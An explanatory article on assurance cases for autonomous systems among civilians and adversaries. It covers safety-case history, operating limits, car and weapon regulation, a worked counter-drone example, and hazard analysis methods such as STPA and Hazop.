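# Assurance cases for autonomous systems that operate among civilians and adversaries

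## What an assurance case is, and why bystanders and adversaries make it harder

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in stated conditions. Engineers usually write one for a regulator or customer who has to decide whether the system may go into service. An assurance case whose main claim is only about safety is called a safety case, which is the older term. The definition in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) requires a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" and limits it to one use in one setting. Assurance cases can also cover other properties. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on the automatic review of assurance cases, lists security and reliability alongside safety, and for a weapon one would add lawfulness.

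Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, call a system autonomous if it achieves predefined goals as the situation demands, without human control or detailed programming. A washing machine is only automatic because its makers specified every step, whereas a driverless car may have to respond to a mattress in the road that its makers wrote no instructions for. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, traces the difficulty to these systems' ability to respond to the unexpected, which is why people want them but also makes it hard to vouch for what they will do.

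### Claim, argument and evidence

Suppose a two-year-old visits a garden with a pond at weekends. Her grandfather has fenced the pond and tells her parents that she can't reach the water on her own. That assertion is his claim. His evidence is that the fence is smooth and chest-high, the gap beneath it is narrower than a hand, the latch is well above the child's reach, and the gate swung shut and latched on each of fifty tries.

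None of those facts is about a child and water, so the argument has to explain why they are enough to support the claim. She could get in over the fence, under it or through the gate, and he has a reason to rule out each route. That each route is ruled out is a smaller claim with its own evidence. A real assurance case divides claims like this through many levels, often with a diagram to keep track. The argument also assumes that there is no other way in. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) gives an aircraft example, in which an engineer who argues that a component is safe in the air, on the ground and in between has assumed that it has no other mode.

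A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or its support insufficient, such as a garden chair beside the fence. It must be specific enough that someone can look for it, so "something could go wrong" doesn't count. Rushby recommends deliberately searching for defeaters, because people who have written an argument tend to notice whatever confirms it.

The grandfather's claim also has limits, because he tried the gate in July and a wooden gate may stick in January. The operating conditions of a system are the places, weather, traffic, tasks and people for which somebody has approved it (the car industry calls them the "operational design domain"). Much of the evidence about a machine inside those conditions comes from test and evaluation, the planned collection of performance data and the judgement of what the data show. For the gate, the fifty swings are the data, and deciding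 that fifty is enough is the judgement. Even in a good case, the reasoning is what Rushby calls inductive, meaning that the evidence strongly supports the claim but cannot guarantee it.

### Where the practice came from

Britain's nuclear industry was the first to adopt safety cases. After a fire at Windscale in 1957, the Nuclear Installations Acts of 1959 and 1965 introduced licences for nuclear sites and, with them, the safety case, according to *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016), a review of six industries. The chemical industry followed after an explosion at Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974 and a plant at Seveso in Italy released a cloud of dioxin in 1976.

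The offshore oil industry adopted the idea late, after the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea exploded in 1988 and 167 men died. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that every owner and operator of an offshore installation prepare a safety case and submit it to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator. The government introduced regulations requiring this in 1992, and HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005 (SI 2005/3117) Post Implementation Review* (2020) confirms that operating without an accepted case is a criminal offence. Cullen's *The Development of Safety Legislation* (1996) points out that prosecutors can also charge an operator who departs from the procedures in its own safety case.

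The railways got their own safety case regulations in 1994, while the government was breaking up and selling British Rail. In 1996, the Ministry of Defence made safety cases an essential part of buying equipment.

For much of this time a safety case was a long narrative, and readers had to work out the reasoning for themselves. According to Rushby's account, British engineers in the late 1970s were considering an American reactor design in which computers did more of the work, including emergency shutdown. They could find no good way to fit the computers into the narrative, so they required an explicit argument for why the evidence was sufficient.

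### How a case differs from a checklist

In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery in Northumberland and blocked the only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Two years later the law required every seam to have two shafts or outlets. Cullen compares that rule with the British chemical-plant regulations of 1984, which require a manufacturer to show that it has found its plant's major hazards and has adequate controls for them. A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm in some conditions. Anyone can check the mining rule by counting shafts, and Cullen grants that such rules let people know what the law expects of them and let inspectors enforce it consistently. But a specific rule goes out of date, can't cover every contingency, and may leave the operator feeling that safety is the rule-maker's job.

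Modern checklists cover more than the number of shafts. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial airliners, has 71 objectives for the most critical software. Rushby points out that such documents specify the evidence but leave out the argument. The committee presumably had an argument in mind but didn't write it down.

Checklists have worked despite this. Rushby, writing in 2015, knew of no serious airliner incident that investigators had traced to faulty software rather than to faulty requirements for it. Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence that regulation with safety cases works better than regulation without them. Reportable offshore accidents in Britain did fall by more than 75% within a decade of the switch to safety cases, a figure Rushby cites, but the years after Piper Alpha also brought compulsory emergency shutdown valves and new fire rules, so the fall can't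 all be credited to safety cases. When HSE surveyed offshore companies, safety representatives and its own inspectors, the vast majority thought the regime was the most effective way to control major hazards. Their opinion is some evidence, but they have worked inside the regime and may have little to compare it with.

The better reason to want an explicit argument for an autonomous system is that the existing checklists were written for other kinds of systems. Adler and Klaes observe that when an argument is unstated, nobody notices that it has failed once its assumptions stop holding. One old assumption is that safety functions are simple, like a light barrier that shuts a machine down. For the most demanding class of safety function, the standards they discuss set a target of one failure in 10,000 to 100,000 demands. Classifiers learned from data commonly err between one time in ten and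 one time in a thousand. Following the existing checklists does not close that gap. An explicit argument might, for instance by showing that a second sensor catches most of the errors. If the argument is bad, a reviewer can at least see which step to challenge.

Assurance cases can also turn into box-ticking, as Haddon-Cave (2017) said happened with the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft whose assurance case missed obvious risks.

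### People who never agreed to the risk

A bystander is anyone the system may harm who is neither its user nor a lawful target. Unlike a test driver, a bystander has no contract or wage, and Dstl notes that bystanders are also less likely to benefit directly from the system. British safety practice lets an operator stop reducing a tolerable risk once the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the gain. Sujan and colleagues report an ethical objection to this rule, which they find strongest after accidents whose victims had no part in the activity, such as people living near a plant that leaked. An assurance case probably has to meet a higher standard for bystanders than for staff.

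Bystanders have no training either, so engineers lose some of their easiest protections. Adler and Klaes describe an infrared camera that detects workers by their warmth. This relies on clothing not hiding the heat, which the manufacturer can ensure inside a factory by restricting what workers wear. Nobody can impose that restriction on the people in a town. Engineers also can't rely on manuals or safety briefings to protect bystanders, and mostly can't rely on warning signs.

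People's behavior is also hard to predict, especially that of children and drunk people. To swerve around a pedestrian, a robot has to forecast where the pedestrian will be in two seconds. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) gives trespassers as an example of an outside factor that human-operated systems can often manage better than autonomous ones. A security guard who sees a teenager climbing a fence on a dare has a fair idea of what is going on, but an autonomous system's software may have no category for it.

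### People who want the system to fail

An adversary is a person or group that deliberately tries to make the system fail or cause harm, and adapts to its defences. The two-year-old has a ten-year-old brother, who props the gate open with a stone because his ball has gone into the pond. The gate closed in all fifty tests, but none of them included a stone, so they give no evidence about this case.

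Any failure rate that engineers measure in ordinary use is an average over the conditions that happened to come up. Suppose a camera works well except when the sun is low behind the target, which happens for an hour a day. Its average failure rate looks good. But an adversary who learns about the weakness will attack during that hour every time, and the system will fail far more often than the rate in the test report. The measurement was correct, but it described a mix of conditions that the adversary has no reason to reproduce.

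Partly for this reason, Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019), in *Disruptive innovations and disruptive assurance*, doubt that developers can establish the safety of driverless cars just by accumulating trials and road experience. In their view, a system that isn't secure isn't safe. An attack can be as simple as covering up a stop sign, one of their examples. Dstl describes stealthier attacks, such as changing an image in ways no human would notice, or tampering with a small part of the training data so that the software misbehaves only in very specific circumstances. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find these.

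Nobody can argue that a system withstands every conceivable opponent. An assurance case therefore needs a threat model, a statement of which adversaries its writers considered and what access, knowledge and resources they assumed those adversaries had. In the pond example, the threat model might be one boy with stones and no tools.

Bystanders and adversaries are harder to handle together than separately. An attacker can make a hostile drone look like a delivery drone, or route it over a busy street where shooting it down would hurt people. Any rule that makes the system slower to fire near civilians protects them, but an attacker can exploit it by staying close to them.

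### What a safe stop means

An autonomous system needs a fallback, which is an action it takes by itself when it cannot continue safely, such as stopping or holding fire. A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks the system during use and forces the fallback when a limit is crossed. An override is a human action that stops, vetoes or replaces what the system is doing. How much these protect people depends on whether the system has a harmless state to fall back to.

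| | Driverless car | Counter-drone system | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is nearby | Passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, other drivers | People on the ground below; anyone aboard a harmless aircraft | Civilians and friendly troops |
| Who is hostile | Usually nobody; occasionally a vandal, thief or hacker | A few drone operators among much ordinary traffic | An organised enemy who studies the weapon |
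| What a safe stop means | Standing still somewhere out of traffic | Holding fire, which spares harmless aircraft and lets hostile ones through | Holding fire, which spares civilians and may leave troops, or people they protect, undefended |

Stopping is often the right response for the car, which makes the assurance case much simpler. Dstl explains that if engineers have high confidence in a simple conventional monitor that brings the vehicle to a safe standstill, they may need less confidence in the AI it checks. But a car that is safe when stopped in a parking bay may not be safe in the middle lane of a motorway or on a level crossing.

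An autonomous car can pull over when it is unsure, but a counter-drone system has no comparably safe fallback. If it holds fire whenever it is unsure, it spares a helicopter but also lets through a drone carrying explosives. The same problem applies to a weapon protecting a convoy. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes a general top-level claim that, within its defined scope, a system will achieve its intended outcomes and will do so without introducing unacceptable risks. A car that pulls over temporarily fails to achieve its intended outcome and delays its passengers, whereas people may die if a defensive system fails to achieve its own.

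An adversary can also target the fallback. Dstl warns that opponents could exploit a purely "benevolent" design, one that always gives way, to stop it from doing its job. Anyone can hold up a car this way by standing in front of it, but that is mostly a prank. If a system holds fire whenever its sensors are confused, an adversary can attack by confusing them.

### A power station beside a town

Mistakes with counter-drone weapons near civilians have already happened. In February 2026 US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) fired a high-energy laser near El Paso, Texas, at what it took for a drug cartel's drone. An official quoted by WRVO (2026) said that the object appears to have been a metallic party balloon and that the laser brought it down, but OPB's *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that the shot hit no target. The aviation regulator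 grounded every aircraft in the area for some hours because it was concerned about a laser near commercial planes, according to The Independent's *What to know about the counter drone technology*. Later that month a military laser shot down one of CBP's own drones. CBP hadn't told the Pentagon that it would be flying there, according to CBS News' *Military laser misfire downs CBP drone in West Texas*.

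These reports don't describe a laser choosing its own targets, so they are evidence more about identification and coordination than about autonomy. By September, military officials were saying that 11 drones had been downed in less than two weeks and that drone activity had fallen by three-quarters, according to CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon*. For an assurance case, one would also want to know how many harmless aircraft passed through in that time and how many the system classified as hostile.

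The figures in this example are invented, because news reports leave such numbers out, and they describe no real product. A counter-drone system guards a power station beside a town. It sees 10,000 aircraft a year, of which 20 are hostile. It detects 95% of the hostile aircraft and wrongly labels 0.5% of the harmless ones hostile. It is allowed to fire on at most one harmless aircraft in ten years. The amount of traffic is plausible, since The Independent reports that officials told Congress of more than 27,000 drones within 500 metres of the southern US border in the last six months of 2024.

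The system has to be good at discrimination, which means telling apart the things it must treat differently, here a hostile drone and a medical helicopter. A false alarm is a harmless object labelled as a target, and the 0.5% is a false-alarm rate. A false engagement is the use of force against a harmless object or person, and the limit of one in ten years applies to false engagements. Other checks can come between the label and the shot, such as a second sensor, a call to air traffic control, or an operator with an override.

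The figures don't show whether the 95% was measured on clear days against slow drones, or who sends the 20 hostile aircraft and what those people know about the system. The limit on harmless aircraft also doesn't protect everyone in the town. If the system correctly identifies a hostile drone and shoots it down over the market square, the wreckage could still hit people there.

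## Deciding what the case must show

The main claim of an assurance case is the statement that everything else in the case has to support. If the power station's owner claims only that the counter-drone system is safe and effective, nobody can test the claim, because it doesn't specify which software is running, which drones and weather it covers, or how many mistakes would make the system unsafe. The engineers then can't tell which evidence to collect, and the reviewer can't tell whether there is enough.

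### Writing the main claim

For the same invented system, a usable claim might read:

> When visibility is at least two kilometres, software version 4.1 installed at this power station detects at least 95% of the hostile aircraft described in the threat model and fires on harmless aircraft no more than once in ten years on average. The site director accepts the remaining risk and has the authority to switch the system off.

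The version number, the visibility limit and the director are as invented as the rest of the example.

The software version matters because the engineers collected their evidence on only one. Suppose retraining enables version 4.2 to recognise a new model of attack drone but makes it slightly worse at recognising gliders. The old test report would not show this. Commenting on proposed rules for driverless cars, the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) similarly says that a company needs a process for keeping its safety claims valid when it updates the software or widens the operating area.

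With the visibility limit, the engineers don't have to prove anything about aiming in fog, but they have to show that the system detects fog and holds fire in it. Narrow operating conditions make a claim easier to support, but the owner then has to protect the station some other way on foggy days, which attackers can anticipate from weather forecasts.

A system that never fired would meet the limit on harmless aircraft perfectly, which is why the claim also covers detection. Missing 5% of 20 hostile aircraft means missing about one a year, or ten in the decade during which the system may fire on one harmless aircraft. The owner may have good reasons for that trade, but somebody should make it knowingly. (Detecting a drone isn't the same as stopping it, either, and a fuller claim would cover both.)

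The limit has to be on false engagements, because false alarms are too common. If 9,980 harmless aircraft pass each year and the system mislabels 0.5% of them, it raises about 50 false alarms a year, or 500 in ten years. The limit allows it to fire on only one of those 500 aircraft, so the checks between labelling and firing have to stop the other 499. Much of the evidence will have to be about those checks, which a claim about the classifier alone would not cover.

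Even "once in ten years" can mean either an average of one per decade or a limit of one in any given decade. If false engagements happen independently at an average of one per decade, the chance of two or more in a given decade is 1 − 2/e, or about 26%. An owner who wants to promise the town no more than one in a given decade, and to be 95% sure of keeping that promise, needs an average of about one in 28 years. The usable claim uses the first, weaker meaning and includes the words "on average" to make that clear. These figures assume that false engagements are independent, and an adversary can break that assumption by repeating a trick that worked.

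The claim is still incomplete, because the owner would have to add a limit on injuries from falling wreckage. People can also disagree about who counts as being at risk. In May 2026 a representative of Sentient Futures proposed that the UN's rules for driverless cars should count animals as road users, according to the session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. Other experts replied that the draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians, and some wondered whether a car would have to respond to insects if animals counted. They agreed to keep discussing the proposal.

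### How much risk is acceptable

Somebody also has to justify the limit. For cars, the usual comparison is with a human driver. The draft UN rules required an automated car to perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". This standard is easy to explain to the public, and it is higher than the level of the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or texting.

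An automated car's equivalence to a human driver is hard to measure. Consumer Reports and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, both told NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, that the comparison lacks objective criteria. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to say how it will measure equivalence, while the carmakers would rather avoid the comparison until researchers have worked out how to quantify it. The carmakers have a point about the state of the research. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes comparing car and human one scenario at a time, but says that working out which collisions a competent driver could prevent is still a research topic.

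A proposed amendment to the UN experts' guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would let manufacturers choose how to determine what a competent and careful driver would do, provided they explain their method. No approach would be preferred over the others. One firm might model a driver who brakes three-quarters of a second after a hazard appears, and another might start from the crash records of sober drivers. Both firms' cars could pass without being equally safe. A car could also perform better than a careful human overall but be worse at noticing wheelchair users, so an overall comparison does little to protect any particular group of bystanders.

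The absence of unreasonable risk is a looser test, which the UN rules also use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, stresses that the draft sets no single performance metric. The carmakers prefer this test because it allows for collisions that no driver could avoid. It is also familiar in American law, where "unreasonable risk" is part of the definition of motor vehicle safety. But as Consumer Reports points out, American regulators mostly decide what is unreasonable when they investigate defects, after the cars are on the road. The test therefore gives engineers very little guidance in advance on how good the brakes, for example, need to be.

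The British rule requires risk to be reduced as far as reasonably practicable, unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a second sensor for the power station costs £3 million and would prevent, on the best estimate, 0.05 deaths over its lifetime. If preventing one death is worth about £2 million, roughly the figure that British government analysts use, the sensor's benefit is worth £100,000. The sensor costs thirty times that, so the operator may leave it out. The weakness is that the operator, who would pay for the sensor, usually does this calculation. The calculation is even less reliable when there is an adversary, because the benefit then depends on how often someone will try to fool the first sensor, which nobody knows.

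A fixed numerical limit leaves less room for interpretation. The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, require manufacturers to document that the driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks to occupants and other road users. An annex gives an indicative figure of one death per ten million hours of operation. A million cars, each driven for 1,000 hours a year, could kill 100 people a year without exceeding that figure. Likewise, under the invented counter-drone limit, fifty power stations that each bought the system could together fire on five harmless aircraft a year without any owner breaking the rule. Whoever sets a limit should say whether it applies to one machine or to all of them, and should check that a feasible amount of testing could show that the system meets it.

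Weapons are also subject to the law on the use of force. In armed conflict, an attacker must distinguish military targets from civilians and call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Neither rule sets an error rate, and a lawful attack can still kill bystanders. Commanders weigh harm against advantage for each attack, so the second rule is hard to turn into a specification. In peacetime, the power station would come under ordinary criminal, aviation and human rights law instead of these rules. In many countries, it is a crime to shoot at an aircraft without special authority.

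For the power station, combining several of these is probably the most defensible choice. The owner would first need legal authority. The owner would then have to stay under a fixed limit on harm, which no saving could justify exceeding, and keep reducing the risk below that limit while the cost is reasonable. Comparing the system with a careful human adds little here, because hardly anyone has spent years identifying drones over a town and left a record good enough to compare with.

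### What the rules for cars require

In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that sets vehicle standards, adopted two texts on automated driving with a shared technical basis. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that they differ in legal force. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 treaty whose members include the EU countries, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, which recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a 1998 treaty that also includes the United States, China and Canada. It is a template, and each country decides whether to write it into its own law.

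Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected it to take effect in about a month, but the United Nations (2026) issued a notice on 30 July giving treaty members six months to object. The regulation fails only if more than one-fifth of them object, so it should take effect at the end of January 2027. Even then, cars will still need approval from national authorities, as electrive notes in *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

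Both texts cover cars that do all of the driving within defined operating conditions, including cars that sometimes hand control back to a person. The manufacturer must run a safety management system, meaning a company-wide way of finding and controlling risks, and write a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads. A government approval authority or a designated assessor reviews the case. After approval, the manufacturer must report on how the cars perform. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the rules rely more on these duties than on strict test methods with pass marks.

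The duty to show coverage, meaning how completely the tests represent the situations the car will meet, will probably take the most work. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the relevant clauses of Regulation No. 185. A manufacturer must explain how it chose its test scenarios and state the "methodology, metrics, and targets" by which it judged them sufficient. Assessors look at the combined coverage of all three kinds of testing, and the case counts as robust only if the tests give "reasonable coverage of foreseeable operating conditions and events", including conditions at and beyond the limits of the approved ones. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, goes too far in concluding that miles driven are not evidence, since the clauses include real-world testing. Under them, though, a large mileage won't be enough if all of it was on sunny motorways.

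The carmakers complain that the draft never specified how many scenarios are sufficient, which in their view creates "an infinite test space". They are right that there is no number, but any number would have been arbitrary, and a manufacturer could have met it with easy scenarios. The purpose of a safety case is to make each company defend its own target. The carmakers have a stronger objection to the clause that says the car's driving "shall not cause collisions", because a car can't stop in zero metres and the clause depends heavily on how an assessor interprets "cause".

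They also argue that no country yet has the technical capacity to review safety cases in the depth expected under the rules. If so, the quality of approvals will vary with the skill of the authority, and manufacturers might be tempted to apply where reviewers are least experienced. The text of the rules also needs correcting. A British paper from September 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, identifies requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions that match no requirement. In October Japan proposed reviewing how the rules should treat cars in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions, because investigators may be unable to find out why such a car crashed.

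The rules cover adversaries less thoroughly than accidents. They require cybersecurity measures and safeguards against foreseeable misuse, but their main test is a comparison with a careful human, which gives no standard for attacks that only machines face, such as malicious software updates. Whoever writes the safety case will also have to decide whether someone deliberately covering a stop sign counts as "foreseeable".

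Two voluntary standards help companies write these cases. UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American standards body UL, covers autonomous products. It is largely a long list of things a safety case has to consider, and it sets no minimum level of performance. A company can use it to look for gaps in an argument, much as Rushby recommends looking for defeaters. ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers only road vehicles and concentrates on the engineering. According to BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems*, it gives guidance on achieving and demonstrating safety through design, testing and activities after deployment. It does not apply to systems that were already in use or under development when it was published, so it does not cover many of the driverless cars now on the road.

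In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly steps in after something has gone wrong. Carmakers say NHTSA has no legal power to approve a safety case before cars go on sale. The SELF DRIVE bill, which a House subcommittee approved in February 2026, would require developers of automated driving systems to have a safety case. Critics object that developers would not routinely have to submit it to the regulator. In May, federal safety rules for these systems were still not in force, according to Inside Global Tech.

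The lack of outside review is a serious flaw. Writing a case may still make its writers think harder, but nobody with a different interest will look for missing steps in the argument. Consumer Reports warned that the UN template could turn into "unreviewed self-attestations" under the American system unless NHTSA arranged for independent assessment. The carmakers reply that outside review would expose trade secrets and that qualified reviewers are scarce, and they suggest using separate teams within the company. NHTSA is replacing its 2017 guidance on automated driving and has listed safety cases as a possible chapter, but the new guidance will be voluntary and the comment period runs until July 2027.

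### Weapons, and who accepts the risk

No treaty requires an assurance case for a weapon. The closest requirement is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It requires a state that is developing or acquiring a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". In Britain, military lawyers at a Ministry of Defence centre in Shrivenham carry out these reviews. They check, among other things, whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a specific military target. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policies, including Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons.

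States review their own weapons and don't have to publish the results, so outsiders can rarely challenge a review as they could an assurance case. Under the Red Cross commentary on the protocol, states should judge a weapon by its normal, expected use. That works well enough for a rifle, whose behaviour hardly depends on who it is aimed at. An autonomous weapon may distinguish soldiers from farmers reliably in a desert and badly in a village, so the lawyers need the engineers' test results for each setting, and their conclusion may no longer hold after a software update. An enemy will also try to create abnormal conditions. It seems best to treat the legal review as one branch of the assurance case, with its own claim about a specific version of the weapon in specified conditions.

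British policy has been moving towards combining these pieces. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 policy on dependable AI, covers AI from planning to disposal. It makes named senior officers responsible for the ethical use of AI and requires more senior approval for the riskiest projects. It does not set an acceptable error rate, so each project still has to find a limit and justify it.

The British armed forces have a system of duty holders for accepting the remaining risk. It grew out of Haddon-Cave's review of the 2006 loss of a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, which killed all 14 people aboard. So many organisations shared responsibility for the aircraft's safety that no one person was clearly accountable for it. Military aviation now has three levels of duty holder, from the head of the service down to the commander in charge of day-to-day flying. Each is personally accountable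 for the risk to life from the activity. A commander who can't reduce the risk to a level that is both tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable must stop the activity or refer the problem to the next level up.

The site director in the invented claim plays the same part, but works for the company that would have to pay for a second sensor. The people whom falling wreckage might hit work for somebody else, so the town could reasonably want a regulator to sign as well. Duty holders in the armed forces have a different problem, because a commander with thirty years' experience of judging pilots may have no sense of when a classifier is likely to fail.

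British defence practice also divides the safety argument in two. Equipment is "safe to operate" if its design and condition are sound, and the people who supply and maintain it are mainly responsible for showing this. The duty holder makes sure that trained people "operate safely" by following procedures and staying within the equipment's limits. With an autonomous weapon, this division becomes less clear because the software makes decisions that used to belong to the crew. If the weapon fires on an ambulance, the fault could lie in the design or in the operation, and the people writing each argument could assume that the other covers it. Spayne and colleagues propose a single argument that covers both the machine and its use.

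They also conclude that some systems can never be certified. This is most plausible for a weapon that keeps learning in service, because the version named in the claim would soon be out of date. For other systems, the answer may depend on where they operate. A weapon that nobody could certify for use in a town might be acceptable on an empty stretch of sea, if its owner can show that the area is empty and that the weapon will stay there.

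## Finding the ways harm can arise, by accident and by attack

The main claim for the power station limits how often the counter-drone system may fire on a harmless aircraft. Before choosing tests and safeguards, the engineers have to work out how that could happen and what other harm the system could do. An old method is to ask, for each part, what would happen if it broke. This finds failures such as a burnt-out radar, but it can miss accidents in which nothing breaks.

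*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes a spacecraft whose legs vibrate as they unfold during landing. The sensors register the vibration as touchdown, and the computer switches off the thrusters while the craft is still in the air. Every part works and the software follows its instructions, but the computer has the wrong information about where the craft is. Engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from MIT, to look for accidents of this kind. It suits autonomous systems because many of their worst mistakes are likely to be commands that would have been right in another situation.

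### From losses to unsafe commands

The *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018) divides the work into four steps. The analysts begin by identifying losses, which are outcomes that the system's stakeholders would find unacceptable. For the power station, these could be deaths or injuries, damage to a harmless aircraft, and damage to the station. Then they list the hazards that could lead to those losses: a harmless aircraft is in the line of fire, a hostile drone is within reach of the station with nothing to stop it, or wreckage is falling towards people.

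Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards and describing them without naming components. "Radar failure" doesn't belong on the list because it is only one possible cause of a hazard, and including it this early makes less obvious causes easier to overlook. "The weapon is loaded" doesn't belong either, because the weapon has to be loaded to do its job.

Next the analysts diagram who controls what and what feedback each controller gets. At the power station, the site director authorises the operator, the operator can veto the software, and the software aims and fires the weapon. For feedback, radar and cameras send data to the software, which shows aircraft tracks on the operator's screen, and the operator reports to the director. Air traffic control supplies flight information but has no authority over the weapon. Each controller, human or software, acts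 on its current picture of whatever it controls, called a process model, and the spacecraft's process model was wrong.

The drawing also helps people notice missing feedback. A drawing might have revealed the missing link between the Pentagon and the border agency whose drone the military shot down with a laser.

In the third step, the analysts ask how each command could be unsafe. A controller can give a command when it shouldn't, fail to give it when it should, give it at the wrong time, or keep it up for too long or too short a time. For the command "fire", the unsafe cases include a shot at a medical helicopter, no shot at a drone heading for the transformers, a shot so late that the drone is already over the market square, and a laser that stays on after the drone has fallen and hits an airliner behind it. Each entry has to state the circumstances that make it unsafe, because nobody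 would have built in a command that was unsafe in all circumstances.

In the last step, analysts ask why each unsafe command might occur. The handbook's main example is an automatic brake controller that doesn't brake after an aircraft lands. One possible reason is that the wheel-speed reading briefly drops to zero while the anti-skid system is working, so the controller's process model wrongly shows that the aircraft has stopped. The analysts also consider safe commands that never reach the brakes. To cover attacks, they also ask how an adversary could produce the same wrong reading or faulty logic, for instance by forging or delaying the wheel-speed reading. The earlier steps stay the same, so safety and security engineers can work from one set of hazards and one drawing.

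STPA can identify up to a few thousand requirements for something as complex as helicopter operations, according to *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* (2025), and engineers have little help in ranking them. Young and Leveson proposed a security version, STPA-Sec, as *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) recounts. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* objects that it leaves out security problems that aren't safety problems, such as data leaks. For a weapon, the two are hard to separate. A leaked list of the conditions in which the system holds fire hurts nobody by itself, but an attacker could use it to choose when to attack. The handbook partly answers the objection by prompting analysts to consider what an adversary could find out.

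### Why security belongs in the safety analysis

Safety engineers have traditionally dealt with accidents and security engineers with attacks, each under their own standards. The British standards body, BSI, rejects this separation in *Connected automotive ecosystems* (2018), a code of practice for the car industry usually known as PAS 11281. BSI considers a safety case incomplete without security, and doesn't accept custom-built hardware or isolation from outside networks as a reason to leave security out.

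An attack can defeat several safeguards at once. If a driverless truck fails to detect an obstacle one time in a thousand, and its emergency stop also fails one time in a thousand, both fail together one time in a million, provided the failures are independent. *Incorporating Attacks Modeling into Safety Process*, by Šurković, Hanić and colleagues, examines an autonomous quarry and concludes that an attacker who flooded a vehicle's internal network with irrelevant data could disrupt obstacle detection and block the emergency stop together. The one-in-a-million figure doesn't apply to such an attack, because both failures would have the same cause.

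Šurković and colleagues started from the quarry's existing list of hazards and asked which attacks could cause them. A company that already has a safety case can start this way with little extra work, but it may miss hazards that only an attacker would create, such as a stolen truck driven at the site office.

Safety and security can also conflict. BSI observes that safety engineers usually publicise a hazard so that others can act on it, for example by grounding an aircraft, whereas security engineers tend to keep a weakness quiet until they have a fix. If the power station's engineers discover that the system can't detect a certain kind of drone, warning every other owner protects their sites but also makes attackers more likely to hear of the weakness.

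The current edition of PAS 11281, BSI's *Connected automotive ecosystems* (April 2026), covers physical as well as cyber risks. BSI suggests a rough division of labour in which security staff identify threats and weaknesses, and safety staff assess the harm that would follow. The document is only guidance, and it covers only vehicles (on and off the road) and their supporting systems. However, little of this reasoning depends on the system being a vehicle.

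### What TIGARS found missing

A British and Japanese research project called TIGARS tried out PAS 11281 on a golf cart. The cart had cameras, a laser rangefinder (lidar) and image-recognition software, and was meant to work as a taxi on private land. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) reported the results in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*. Although some of the team had written PAS 11281 and so had reason to favour it, they expected the industry to find it challenging.

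The TIGARS team used a hazard and operability study, or Hazop, an older method than STPA. In a Hazop, analysts go through the data passing between components and ask what would happen if it were missing or wrong. The team added malicious acts to the possible causes. One entry dealt with a missing camera image, which could result from a hardware fault or from someone tampering with the lens. Either way, the hazard was an unnecessary emergency stop by the cart. The team recommended automatic checks that the camera feed was live and the picture usable. Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher, in *Impact of security on safety*, point out that an attacker could choose when such a stop happens, for instance when the vehicle is in the middle of a junction.

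The cart also stopped when no one was attacking it. In laboratory tests it sometimes misjudged an object at a fixed, safe distance as too close, and a single brake signal could stop it completely. The proposed remedy was to brake only after several signals in a row. That should prevent many unnecessary stops, but it also delays necessary ones. At five metres per second, a cart that waits an extra fifth of a second travels another metre before braking, which may be enough to hit a pedestrian.

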